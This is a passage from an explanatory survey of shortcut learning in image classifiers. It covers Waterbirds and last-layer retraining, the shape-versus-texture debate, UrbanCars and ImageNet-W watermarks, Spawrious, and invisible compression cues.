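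### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues also looked at what a network has learned about birds when it gets them wrong. They tested networks on the usual images and on the same birds against plain grey:

| Training images | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
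| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds could tell the birds apart almost as well as one trained on images of birds with no background. It made mistakes because the background overrode what it had computed about the bird.

The network's last layer combines information about the bird and the background by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation (2,048 in a ResNet-50). Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a Waterbirds image is close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. For instance, if the bird contributes +2 towards the right answer and the background −3, the network is wrong, but halving the background's contribution would make it right.

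Their method, deep feature reweighting, changes only this last step:

1. Train the whole network on the usual, unbalanced data.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, and discard that layer.
3. Compute the representations of some held-out images, with equal numbers from each of the four groups.
4. Fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression, a standard method for linear classifiers, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.

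They retrain the last layer ten times on different balanced samples and average the results. On Waterbirds this takes about 500 images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO's 91.4%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The representation was the same before and after, so the 18-point gain in worst-group accuracy came entirely from the last layer.

Group DRO seems to work in much the same way. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) compared it with ordinary training. Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% for ordinary training, while group DRO went from 90.6% to 90%. Group DRO should have kept its lead if it had produced a better representation of birds.

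A network can therefore encode a core feature and still give it too little weight in its answers. This goes against the approach behind IRM, which looks for a representation without the spurious feature. Refitting the last layer makes the network use the background less but leaves it in the representation. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that a linear classifier can read the spurious feature from the representation just as easily afterwards.

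### What pretraining and balanced data contribute

Networks seem to learn about birds mostly from ImageNet pretraining, not from ordinary training on Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network without ImageNet pretraining, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and refitting the last layer raised it only to 53.9%, barely better than guessing. An ImageNet network with no training on Waterbirds beyond a new last layer reached 88.7%. Izmailov and colleagues got 94% this way from ConvNeXt Large, a newer network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet that has many of the same bird species among its classes. Also training the rest of the network on Waterbirds raised that only to 94.3%.

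The finding does not depend entirely on pretraining, though. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of a network trained from scratch on CelebA, its score rose from 39.8% to 85.0%. CelebA has over 160,000 training images, enough for a network to learn useful features, while the 4,795 images in Waterbirds are too few.

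A network can also score well after refitting without having learned much about the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on only the digits in the top half of their two-part images, then fitted a new last layer to recognise the bottom half. It scored 92.5% when the bottom half was another digit, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for cars and trucks. A network trained only on digits can thus have features that happen to separate coats from dresses. Networks trained on whole images did no better than this network on clothing or on cars and trucks when the two halves had agreed in every training image. They did better when the halves had agreed in 99% or 95% of the images, so seeing some mismatched images helped.

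The method also requires someone to know the spurious feature and label the groups in a balanced set of held-out images. Those images are informative enough that when Kirichenko and colleagues trained an entire ImageNet-pretrained network on them alone, worst-group accuracy was 89.3%. The comparison with group DRO is uneven because group DRO used the held-out images only to choose its settings. When they instead refitted the last layer on balanced images from the training set, worst-group accuracy was 90.2%, a little below group DRO's.

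Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical images. They found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Objections to the dataset

Pasted birds look artificial, so a model may fail on them for reasons unrelated to the background. *SpurLens* (2025) raises this concern about multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text. These models have not learned the correlation between birds and backgrounds from Waterbirds' training set, and may fail simply because the pictures are odd. Still, all the multimodal models it tested were less accurate when the background did not fit the bird, which it interprets as a sign of spurious correlations. Pasting cannot fully explain the failures of ordinary classifiers either,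 because CelebA's photographs are real and ordinary training has a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% there, against an average of 94.9%. Pasting also has the advantage of letting the experimenter control the background without changing the bird.

A more serious limitation is that Waterbirds has only one planted shortcut, with two values, and the experimenter knows what it is. Later datasets include several shortcuts at once. Group DRO does tolerate some error in the choice of groups. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method used gender and 37.8% for ordinary training. But lipstick is closely related to gender, and someone still had to suspect a cue of that kind.

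Even in Waterbirds, the four group labels don't capture everything that affects worst-group accuracy. *Mind the Tail* (2026) trained networks on small subsets of the data. Worst-group accuracy was 52.3% when the images were chosen at random and 63.7% when the subset had a better mix of the four groups. With that same mix, training on easy images gave 64.0%, while training on difficult ones gave 52.2%, about the same as choosing at random.

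*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy for all four groups. Its ordinary network scored 95.3% for landbirds on land, 77.0% for waterbirds on water, 40.8% for landbirds on water and 12.5% for waterbirds on land. Even when the background matched, the network did 18 percentage points worse on waterbirds than on landbirds. A likely reason is the shortage of waterbirds in training, so the low accuracy on waterbirds on land is not due only to reliance on the background.

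### Scores since 2022

Strong pretrained networks have left little room for improvement on Waterbirds. In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% by refitting the last layer of a ConvNeXt Large trained on the dataset. The same kind of network scored 88.9% with ordinary training alone. Across the 78 models they trained, worst-group accuracy after refitting rose nearly linearly with average accuracy. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of how well a method learns features, especially with large-scale pretraining.

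*Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) notes that Waterbirds is still widely used. Some recent methods build on the idea that a trained network already contains the features it needs. *HSFM* (2026) keeps the network frozen and improves only the classifier, using the examples that are hardest for it. It reports consistent gains in worst-group accuracy but warns that they depend on how informative the frozen features are. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) works on the images instead. It needs someone to mark the bird in 287 of them, which took an annotator a little over four hours, and then trains a detector to separate birds from backgrounds in the rest.

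Gowda and colleagues used language models to guide the training of vision networks. One version trains the network so that similarities between its representations match similarities between written descriptions of the classes. The other passes the representation through a frozen part of a language model. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 12.5% to 18.2% with the first version and 20.2% with the second. Both scores are far below the 74.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got from ordinary training with ImageNet pretraining.

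Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the baseline varies widely. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the penalty on large weights cut the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 74.9% to 24.1%. After they refitted the last layer, the two networks scored 92.9% and 88.0%. Most of the original 51-point gap therefore came from how the last layer weighted the features, and a method can show a large gain over the weaker baseline without improving the representation. A high score on Waterbirds also doesn't guarantee a high ranking on other benchmarks.

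## Shape against texture: cue conflict and cue removal

The background in Waterbirds is not part of the bird, so a classifier clearly should not rely on it. It is less clear whether a network is wrong to recognise an elephant by its wrinkled grey skin, because the skin belongs to the elephant as much as its outline does. In this literature, texture means a surface pattern that looks much the same all over, such as fur or scales, and shape means the contours of an object and its parts.

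Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images whose shape and texture indicate different labels. They concluded that people rely on shape and networks on texture, and this became the standard view. A 2025 re-examination came close to the opposite conclusion about networks, but researchers now dispute that conclusion too.

### A cat with elephant skin

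Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. They combined these into 1,280 images using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and no kind of cat is among its top three answers.

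Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. The networks chose from the same categories. The result is a score called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. People kept a substantial shape bias even when asked to ignore shape and report the texture.

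The formula leaves out the many images on which the model's answer matches neither cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report that their ResNet-50 chose the shape category for 11.7% of the images and the texture category for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 19.5%, but it chose neither category for about 40% of the images.

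### What the experiment seemed to prove

Geirhos and colleagues also concluded that the texture bias comes from the training data, not from the design of the networks. This conclusion has held up well, unlike a second one they drew. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%.

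They also tested networks that can only use patches 9 pixels wide. Such a network's top five answers included the right label for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 10.0% of the repainted images, even after it was trained on them. Tiny patches therefore contain enough information to do fairly well on ImageNet, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks may be taking a shortcut by using them.

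Hermann and colleagues also trace the bias to training. When they trained networks on pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. One cause of the bias is random cropping, a standard step that trains the network on pieces of each photograph, some as small as 8% of it. A small piece often loses the outline but keeps the texture. Cropping at the centre instead raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%. With random crops of at least 64% of the picture, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training, the shape bias reached 62.2% without any paintings.

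Geirhos and colleagues also concluded that relying on shape makes a network more robust, but their own evidence was mixed. They measured mean corruption error, where lower is better, over 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur and snow. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.7, and one trained on both ordinary and repainted images scored 69.3. The network trained only on repainted images, which had the 81% shape bias, scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network. It did beat the ordinary network on most of a separate set of distortions.

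Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the effects of shape bias and repainting by training some networks on edge maps, which are white outlines on black with no texture. A network trained on photographs chose the shape category for 63 of 400 cue-conflict images, compared with 144 for one also trained on repainted images and 155 for one also trained on edge maps. Edge maps raised shape bias the most but did not consistently improve robustness. The most robust networks were trained on photographs blended with repainted edges and had much lower shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) likewise warns against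 inferring causation from the correlation between shape bias and robustness.

Both follow-up studies suggest that ordinary networks compute a good deal about shape but give it little weight, a pattern also seen with Waterbirds. Hermann and colleagues could extract more information about shape from a network's later layers than its answers reflected. Mummadi and colleagues raised shape bias considerably by adjusting only the numbers that rescale and shift a network's internal signals.

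### Objections to the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the way the 2018 test was built.

The texture images keep the colour of their source and often parts of its shape, as well as its texture. This problem is severe for manufactured objects, because Geirhos and colleagues used crowds of the same object as textures. Their "bottle texture" is a picture of many bottles, so a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the shape of a bottle.

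Style transfer also spreads texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the outline is in one place. Networks of this type pool evidence from all positions, which favours the texture category. In a 2018 control experiment that fits this objection, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker, although the researchers considered these images harder to interpret.

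The last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, so someone who was unsure could match the outline in the picture to the outline on the icon. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own experiment, but it had no conflicting cues, so we can't use it to measure how much the icons affected the earlier result.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that the two cues were not equally easy to identify. When 22 people were asked to name both the shape and the texture in the 2018 images, they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Part of people's preference for shape may therefore reflect textures they could not identify. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that results also vary strongly from one kind of object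 to another.

Kim and colleagues also object to the score. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that does so in 80% and 20%. Their new test measures the two abilities separately, using outlines from ten categories with distinctive shapes and scrambled patches from ten with distinctive surfaces. A ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images. The new figure depends on the choice of categories, though. When Kim and colleagues used less distinctive ones, the scores no longer showed clear effects of training methods designed to encourage the use of shape.

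### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues gave up on conflict and measured reliance directly. They weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph, left the others as intact as they could, and recorded the share of its original accuracy that a network kept. They used four alterations:

- Cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces, which disrupts global shape (the overall outline).
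- Do the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also disrupts local shape (the contours of parts).
- Smooth the surfaces with a bilateral filter, a kind of blur that mostly spares edges, to suppress texture.
- Convert the picture to greyscale.

They tested twenty people and twelve networks on 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. The table shows the accuracy that each kept:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
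| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was suppressed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The second ResNet-50, which has the same design but was trained for longer and on more varied alterations of the training images, kept more than twice as much accuracy in the hardest condition. Modern training did not help every network, since EfficientNet kept 24% and MobileNetV3 22%. CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, came closest to people.

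The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with global shape, and the newer results also show that a ResNet-50 can do without much of the global shape. It kept 83% of its accuracy when the outline was in nine pieces. The studies differ mainly on whether the local information it uses is texture or the shape of parts. The style transfer used to make the 2018 images mixed the two.

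### Preference and reliance

Cue conflict measures a model's preference, meaning which cue decides its answer when two cues disagree, while cue removal measures how much the model relies on a cue in ordinary pictures, where the cues agree.

Cue-conflict and cue-removal tests can give very different results. For example, suppose a network gives a category 2 points if the outline matches and 3 points if the texture matches, then picks the category with the most points. In 100 ordinary animal photographs, the outline is always clear, but the texture is clear in only 40 because the animals in the other 60 are too far away.

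- In a conflict test where both cues are clear, texture gets 3 points and shape gets 2 every time, so shape bias is 0%.
- With texture removed, the outline still identifies all 100 animals, so the network keeps 100% of its accuracy.
- With shape removed, the network is right on the 40 photographs with a clear texture and has to guess on the other 60. With 16 categories it gets about 4 of those right, so it keeps about 44%.

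This network always follows texture when the cues conflict, yet its accuracy depends on shape and would not fall if texture were removed. Removing one cue at a time can also mislead. If both cues had been clear in every photograph, removing either one would not have lowered accuracy, and the network would have seemed to rely on neither. Burgert and colleagues therefore also removed cues in pairs. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

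Researchers still use the conflict test, with varying care. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* reports that guidance from language models shifted networks' answers on conflict images towards shape, and describes this as a significant reduction in texture reliance, which a conflict test alone cannot establish. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar shift but calls it a change of preference. It adds a removal test in which shuffling the pieces of an image hurt the new network more than the original, which is better evidence that the new network relies on shape.

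### How much does each filter destroy?

Results from removal tests are comparable only if the alterations are about equally severe. Otherwise, a large drop in accuracy may mean only that one alteration destroyed more information. By Burgert and colleagues' image measurements, the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture in place, while shuffling on a 6 × 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. The 80% figure therefore comes from removing about half of the texture, and the 28% figure from removing most of the shape.

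Shuffling also adds straight edges where the pieces meet. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges from an 8 × 8 shuffle onto unshuffled pictures. The basic ResNet-50 scored 54% with the edges alone and 7% with shuffling, so the edges account for much of the drop but not all. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% and 35% on the same two tests. Some modern training recipes erase or replace rectangles in the training images, which may have made those networks used to such edges. If so, the rise from 28% to 62% partly reflects training on images with artificial edges.

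Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the filters on a common scale. They described each picture by simple measurements of its patterns at several scales and positions, and calculated J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a filter is then

1 − J(altered pictures) / J(clean pictures).

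If J fell from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage would be 0.25. They compared blur, which suppresses texture, with a warp that distorts shape by bending the picture. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, scan an image with small filters. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under warping. By this measure, the networks rely more on texture than on shape, which reverses the 2025 conclusion.

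The matching may not fully explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the filters. They used Gaussian blur, which Burgert and colleagues had found to preserve less shape than the bilateral filter (66% against 80%), so some of the loss under blur may come from lost shape. Warping leaves neighbouring parts joined, while shuffling separates them, so a network that depends on local contours may perform better under warping than under shuffling. The common scale also depends on the chosen measurements, which may not match what a person or network can still recognise. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion holds only for the filters, models, data and measurements they used.

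Comparing people and networks under the same filter avoids much of this problem, because both are given equally damaged pictures. The basic ResNet-50 kept 49 percentage points less accuracy than people when local shape was disrupted, and 18 points less when texture was suppressed. It is therefore more fragile than people to both changes, whichever cue it relies on more.

Even this comparison has limits. Burgert and colleagues split twenty participants among five versions of each picture, so only about four people saw each version. They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 was especially confident about them. The cues that network uses are probably unusually clear in such photographs, so they may not represent ordinary pictures.

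### Is texture a spurious cue?

Results on all 1,000 ImageNet categories suggest that texture matters more for finer distinctions. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept an average of 62% of its accuracy on these categories, compared with 80% on the 16 broad categories. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the 1,000 categories, and the exceptions make sense. Disrupting local shape hurt accuracy unusually little for zebras, spider's webs and guacamole, and suppressing texture hurt it unusually badly for Chesapeake Bay retrievers. Hermann and colleagues point out that ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar shapes, which a network has to tell apart by texture.

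The balance also changes with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on fifteen datasets, five each of everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images. Networks trained on photographs depended most on local shape. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, which doctors also use when they examine skin or stained tissue. This pattern varied between the medical datasets, one of which consisted of greyscale chest X-rays. Performance dropped most when textures were smoothed for networks trained on satellite or aerial images, which is reasonable because fields and residential areas have characteristic patterns but no characteristic outline.

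Texture is often a core feature. An elephant's skin and outline are both part of the animal, whereas the grass behind a cow depends on where the photo was taken. Relying on texture becomes a shortcut only when the link between the texture and the label depends on conditions that can change, such as when a network that recognises cats only by their fur is given a line drawing.

The conflict test can't settle whether a network is using the wrong cue, because a cat with elephant skin has no true label. "Cat" counts as the better answer only because people give it, so shape bias measures agreement with people. Sketches do have an agreed label, so they can be used to test how much relying on texture reduces accuracy. Hermann and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.6% of ImageNet photographs and 22.4% of sketches of the same categories. Their version with a 62.2% shape bias scored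 71.1% and 30.5%, so a large increase in shape bias closed only part of the gap, and some of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on photographs.

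## Several shortcuts at once, including ones people cannot see

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, but most photographs contain several cues that could serve as shortcuts. A network that stops using the background may use another cue instead. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), using UrbanCars, which has two planted shortcuts, and ImageNet-W, which adds a watermark to ordinary ImageNet photographs. They found that methods that reduce reliance on one shortcut often increase reliance on another.

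### Two planted cues

Each UrbanCars image shows a car in the middle and another object to its right, both pasted onto a background. The network has to decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan or hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck or van. Backgrounds are also urban (an alley, a crosswalk) or country (a forest road, a field road), and so are the objects (a fire hydrant or stop sign, a cow or horse). In the training set, the background matches the car 95% of the time. So does the object, and the two cues are independent once the type of car is fixed:

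| | Object matches the car | Object does not match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches the car | 90.25% | 4.75% |
| Background does not match | 4.75% | 0.25% |

A network could do very well without using the car. The background and the object indicate the same label in 90.5% of training images, and that label is correct in 99.7% of those images.

The test set contains every combination equally often. Li and colleagues calculate in-distribution accuracy as for Waterbirds, then measure how far accuracy falls below it when only the background is mismatched (the background gap), when only the object is mismatched (the object gap), and when both are (the combined gap). Worst-group accuracy would usually reflect only the images where both cues mislead, so it could not show which cue a method had dealt with.

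A ResNet-50 with ordinary training was 97.6% accurate on in-distribution images. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points to 82.3% when the background was mismatched, by 11.2 points to 86.4% when the object was mismatched, and by 69.2 points to 28.4% when both were. Guessing would have scored 50%.

The combined gap is much larger than the other two added together. We would expect this if the network adds up its evidence. Suppose the car is worth 3 points, and the background and object 2 points each. With one misleading cue, the right label still wins by 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 points, but with two it loses by 1 point. As with shape and texture, changing one cue at a time would hide the problem.

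Because the images are built in layers, researchers can also change one cue in a single image. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) replaces the background while keeping the car and object in place, or removes the object and restores the background behind it. These edits are interventions on the same image, whereas the gaps compare groups of different images.

### Less of one shortcut, more of another

The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, for some of the methods that Li and colleagues tested:

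| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, labels for both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| EIIL, reference network trained for one epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, reference network trained for two epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
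| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO with background labels cut the background gap to 4.2 points but more than doubled the object gap. Using object labels instead narrowed the object gap and widened the background gap.

Li and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work, but the dataset's design suggests one. In ordinary training, the background already predicts the correct label for most images, so using the object as well lowers the loss only a little. Once a method gives equal weight to images with matching and mismatching backgrounds, the background no longer helps predict the label. The object still predicts it correctly 95% of the time, so using the object now lowers the loss more.

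Some methods also leave the network with less information about cars. Subsampling, for example, discards images until all the groups are the same size. Balancing car type against object kept only about a tenth of the training set, and the background gap rose to 60.2 points. Balancing both cues kept about 1%, and in-distribution accuracy fell to 71.1%.

EIIL infers shortcut labels from a briefly trained reference network, on the assumption that such a network mostly uses the shortcut. Li and colleagues found that an ordinary network learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), its answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. If the reference network is stopped after one epoch, the inferred labels therefore mostly reflect the background, and EIIL reduces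 reliance on the background while reliance on the object grows. If it is stopped after two epochs, reliance on the object falls and reliance on the background grows.

Group DRO with background labels made the object gap worse, but its combined gap was about 12 points smaller than that of ordinary training, and the network became more accurate on images where both cues are misleading. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, did worse both on those images and on images where only the background is mismatched.

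Li and colleagues also count very small increases as amplification. Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, had a background gap of 15.8 points, compared with 15.3 for ordinary training. According to *Inference Dynamics*, the test set has 1,000 images, so each single-cue gap is measured on about 250, and the half-point increase is about one image. The increases in the table are far too large to dismiss this way.

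### The remedy and its requirements

Labels for both shortcuts help. With them, Group DRO's combined gap fell to 16.4 points, but its in-distribution accuracy also fell, to 91.6%. Refitting only the last layer, which worked well on Waterbirds, still left a combined gap of 45.2 points.

Li and colleagues propose a method called Last Layer Ensemble, which needs to know what the shortcuts are but doesn't need labels for them:

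1. For each known shortcut, choose an alteration that breaks it. For UrbanCars, this means swapping backgrounds, or objects, between the two types of car.
2. Train a separate last layer for each alteration, and one for unaltered images, all using the same representation.
3. Train another classifier to recognise which alteration an image has had.
4. At test, combine the scores from the last layers, giving more weight to those trained on the alteration that the image seems to have.

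Li and colleagues keep the last layers separate because an alteration that helps with one shortcut can make another worse. The method reduced all three gaps to under 6 points, with an in-distribution accuracy of 96.7%. However, they tested it on the cues it was designed for, and they say it doesn't address shortcuts of unknown type.

UrbanCars remains difficult for newer models. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) found that most methods for reducing bias gave worse results on it than leaving the model unchanged. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) uses it to test models that match images with text.

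### A watermark nobody planted

Many training images in ImageNet's "carton" (cardboard box) category have a Chinese watermark across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact there. The category's validation images have no such watermark, and a ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of them, compared with 76% of images across all categories.

ImageNet-W is the ImageNet validation set with a transparent watermark over the middle of every image. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut", because Li and colleagues had found that networks respond to a watermark even when its wording is new. With the watermark added, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points over all 1,000 categories but rose by 40 points on cartons. Averaged over all the models they tested, accuracy fell by 10.7 points overall and rose by 26.7 points on cartons.

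The rise on cartons is better evidence of a shortcut than the overall fall. Writing across a box should make it harder to recognise, so something about the writing must count towards "carton". The overall fall could also be due to the watermark covering part of the object. The ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so mistaking things for cartons probably explains only part of the 26.7-point fall.

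More training data reduced the effect without removing it. Adding the watermark still raised CLIP's accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, the collection of web images and captions used to train some versions of CLIP.

On ImageNet, the evidence that reducing one shortcut increases another is weaker than on UrbanCars. Retraining a ResNet-50's last layer on images repainted by style transfer reduced its reliance on texture, while the rise in accuracy on cartons went from 30 points to 36. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per category, so the 6-point difference is three images. Differences between pretrained models are larger. SWAG, pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, lost far less accuracy than a comparable ImageNet network on drawings, sculptures and other renditions (19.8 points against 50.4), but more when the background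 was swapped for one from another category (10.4 against 5.4). Since the two models differ in several ways, this comparison can't show that reducing one problem worsened the other.

### Groups of dogs and groups of places

In UrbanCars, each cue is associated with one label. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, added a case where a background is associated with a group of labels. They used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to make about 152,000 pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis in six kinds of place. They then captioned the pictures with a second program and discarded those whose captions lacked key words such as "dog".

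The one-to-one version gives each breed its own background. In the hard split, 97% of bulldogs are in the jungle in one training environment and 87% in the other, with the rest on a beach. The other breeds are split in the same proportions between their own backgrounds and the beach. In the test set, every bulldog is in the mountains, where most dachshunds were in training.

The many-to-many version links pairs of breeds with pairs of backgrounds. Its hard split looks like this:

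| Breeds | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulldog and dachshund | Beach | Snow | Desert or mountains |
| Labrador and corgi | Mountains | Desert | Beach or snow |

Here the background reveals the pair of breeds but not the breed itself. A network could use the background to choose the pair and the dog's appearance to choose between the two breeds in it. This rule would score 100% in training and 0% at test, because the test backgrounds would always indicate the wrong pair.

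The training data here give the methods from the earlier sections little useful information. Group DRO gives more weight to groups that break the correlation, but the training data contain no such groups. IRM looks for links that change between environments, but "beach or snow means bulldog or dachshund" is true in both. Nothing in the data shows that the dog's appearance is a better basis than the background for choosing the pair of breeds.

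Lynch and colleagues tested six methods on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. All of them scored 98–99% in distribution. The scores on the hard splits were much lower:

| Method | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 71.3% | 58.7% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 60.9% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 60.9% |
| CORAL | 79.7% | 68.0% |
| CausIRL | 80.4% | 68.9% |

The two best methods, CORAL and CausIRL, train the network to produce similar distributions of representations in both environments. "Hard" is a rough label, since Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well an ordinary network did in trials. With the ResNet-50, ordinary training did worse on the medium many-to-many split (53.1%) than on the hard one. The best score on that medium split was IRM's 67.8%.

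The networks' mistakes suggest that they use the background. In the hard one-to-one split, dachshunds appear in snow at test, and the most common mistake was to call a dachshund a labrador, the breed that usually appeared in snow during training. If the networks failed only because the pictures were unfamiliar, there would be no reason to expect this mistake to be the most common.

Many-to-many correlations are also hard for models to handle outside Spawrious. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* applies the same design to sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings, and most standard methods fail almost completely. The exception among them is a method given the exact outline of each vehicle.

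### Traces of the camera

Unlike the cues described so far, those that Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied in *Invisible Shortcuts* are mostly invisible to people. They include the faint marks that a camera, resizing or JPEG compression leaves in the pixels. These cues can become shortcuts because people photograph different things in different ways. In LAION, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

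They began by comparing existing networks. They measured the association between category and compression with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. It was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 categories. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression. But these networks were also trained on more images and categories, and their training differed in small ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the correlation.

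Stojnić and colleagues therefore controlled how strongly compression correlated with category. They combined 11 levels of JPEG quality with two ways of storing colour, which gave 22 settings, and randomly assigned one setting to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They then recompressed every training image, using its category's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. At p = 0, compression gives no information about the category, while at p = 1 it narrows the choice from 1,000 categories to about 45. The quality levels ran from 75 to 95 on JPEG's 100-point scale, so even the lowest was fairly high.

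They trained a network from scratch at each of several values of p and measured three things:

- How well a linear classifier can read the compression setting from the network's representation.
- How well the representation identifies the object, judged by the most similar training images.
- How much compression misleads it. In one test, the training images of the right category have the same compression as the test image and all others have a different one. In the other test, this is reversed. The difference in accuracy between the two is the distraction score.

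As p rose, the setting became easier to read from the representation and the distraction score increased. Weak correlations barely changed accuracy on ordinary test images, but strong ones lowered it. Accuracy rose on test images recompressed by the same rule as the training images, as expected if the network was using compression to identify the category. The results were similar for two networks of a different design, and when the researchers tied categories to the amount of resizing instead of compression.

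This is an intervention on the training data. The photographs, labels and training method were the same at every value of p, so the change in the correlation must have caused the change in the networks. The p = 0 condition rules out recompression itself as the cause, because all of its images were recompressed too. In existing datasets, a correlation always comes with other differences that could explain the result.

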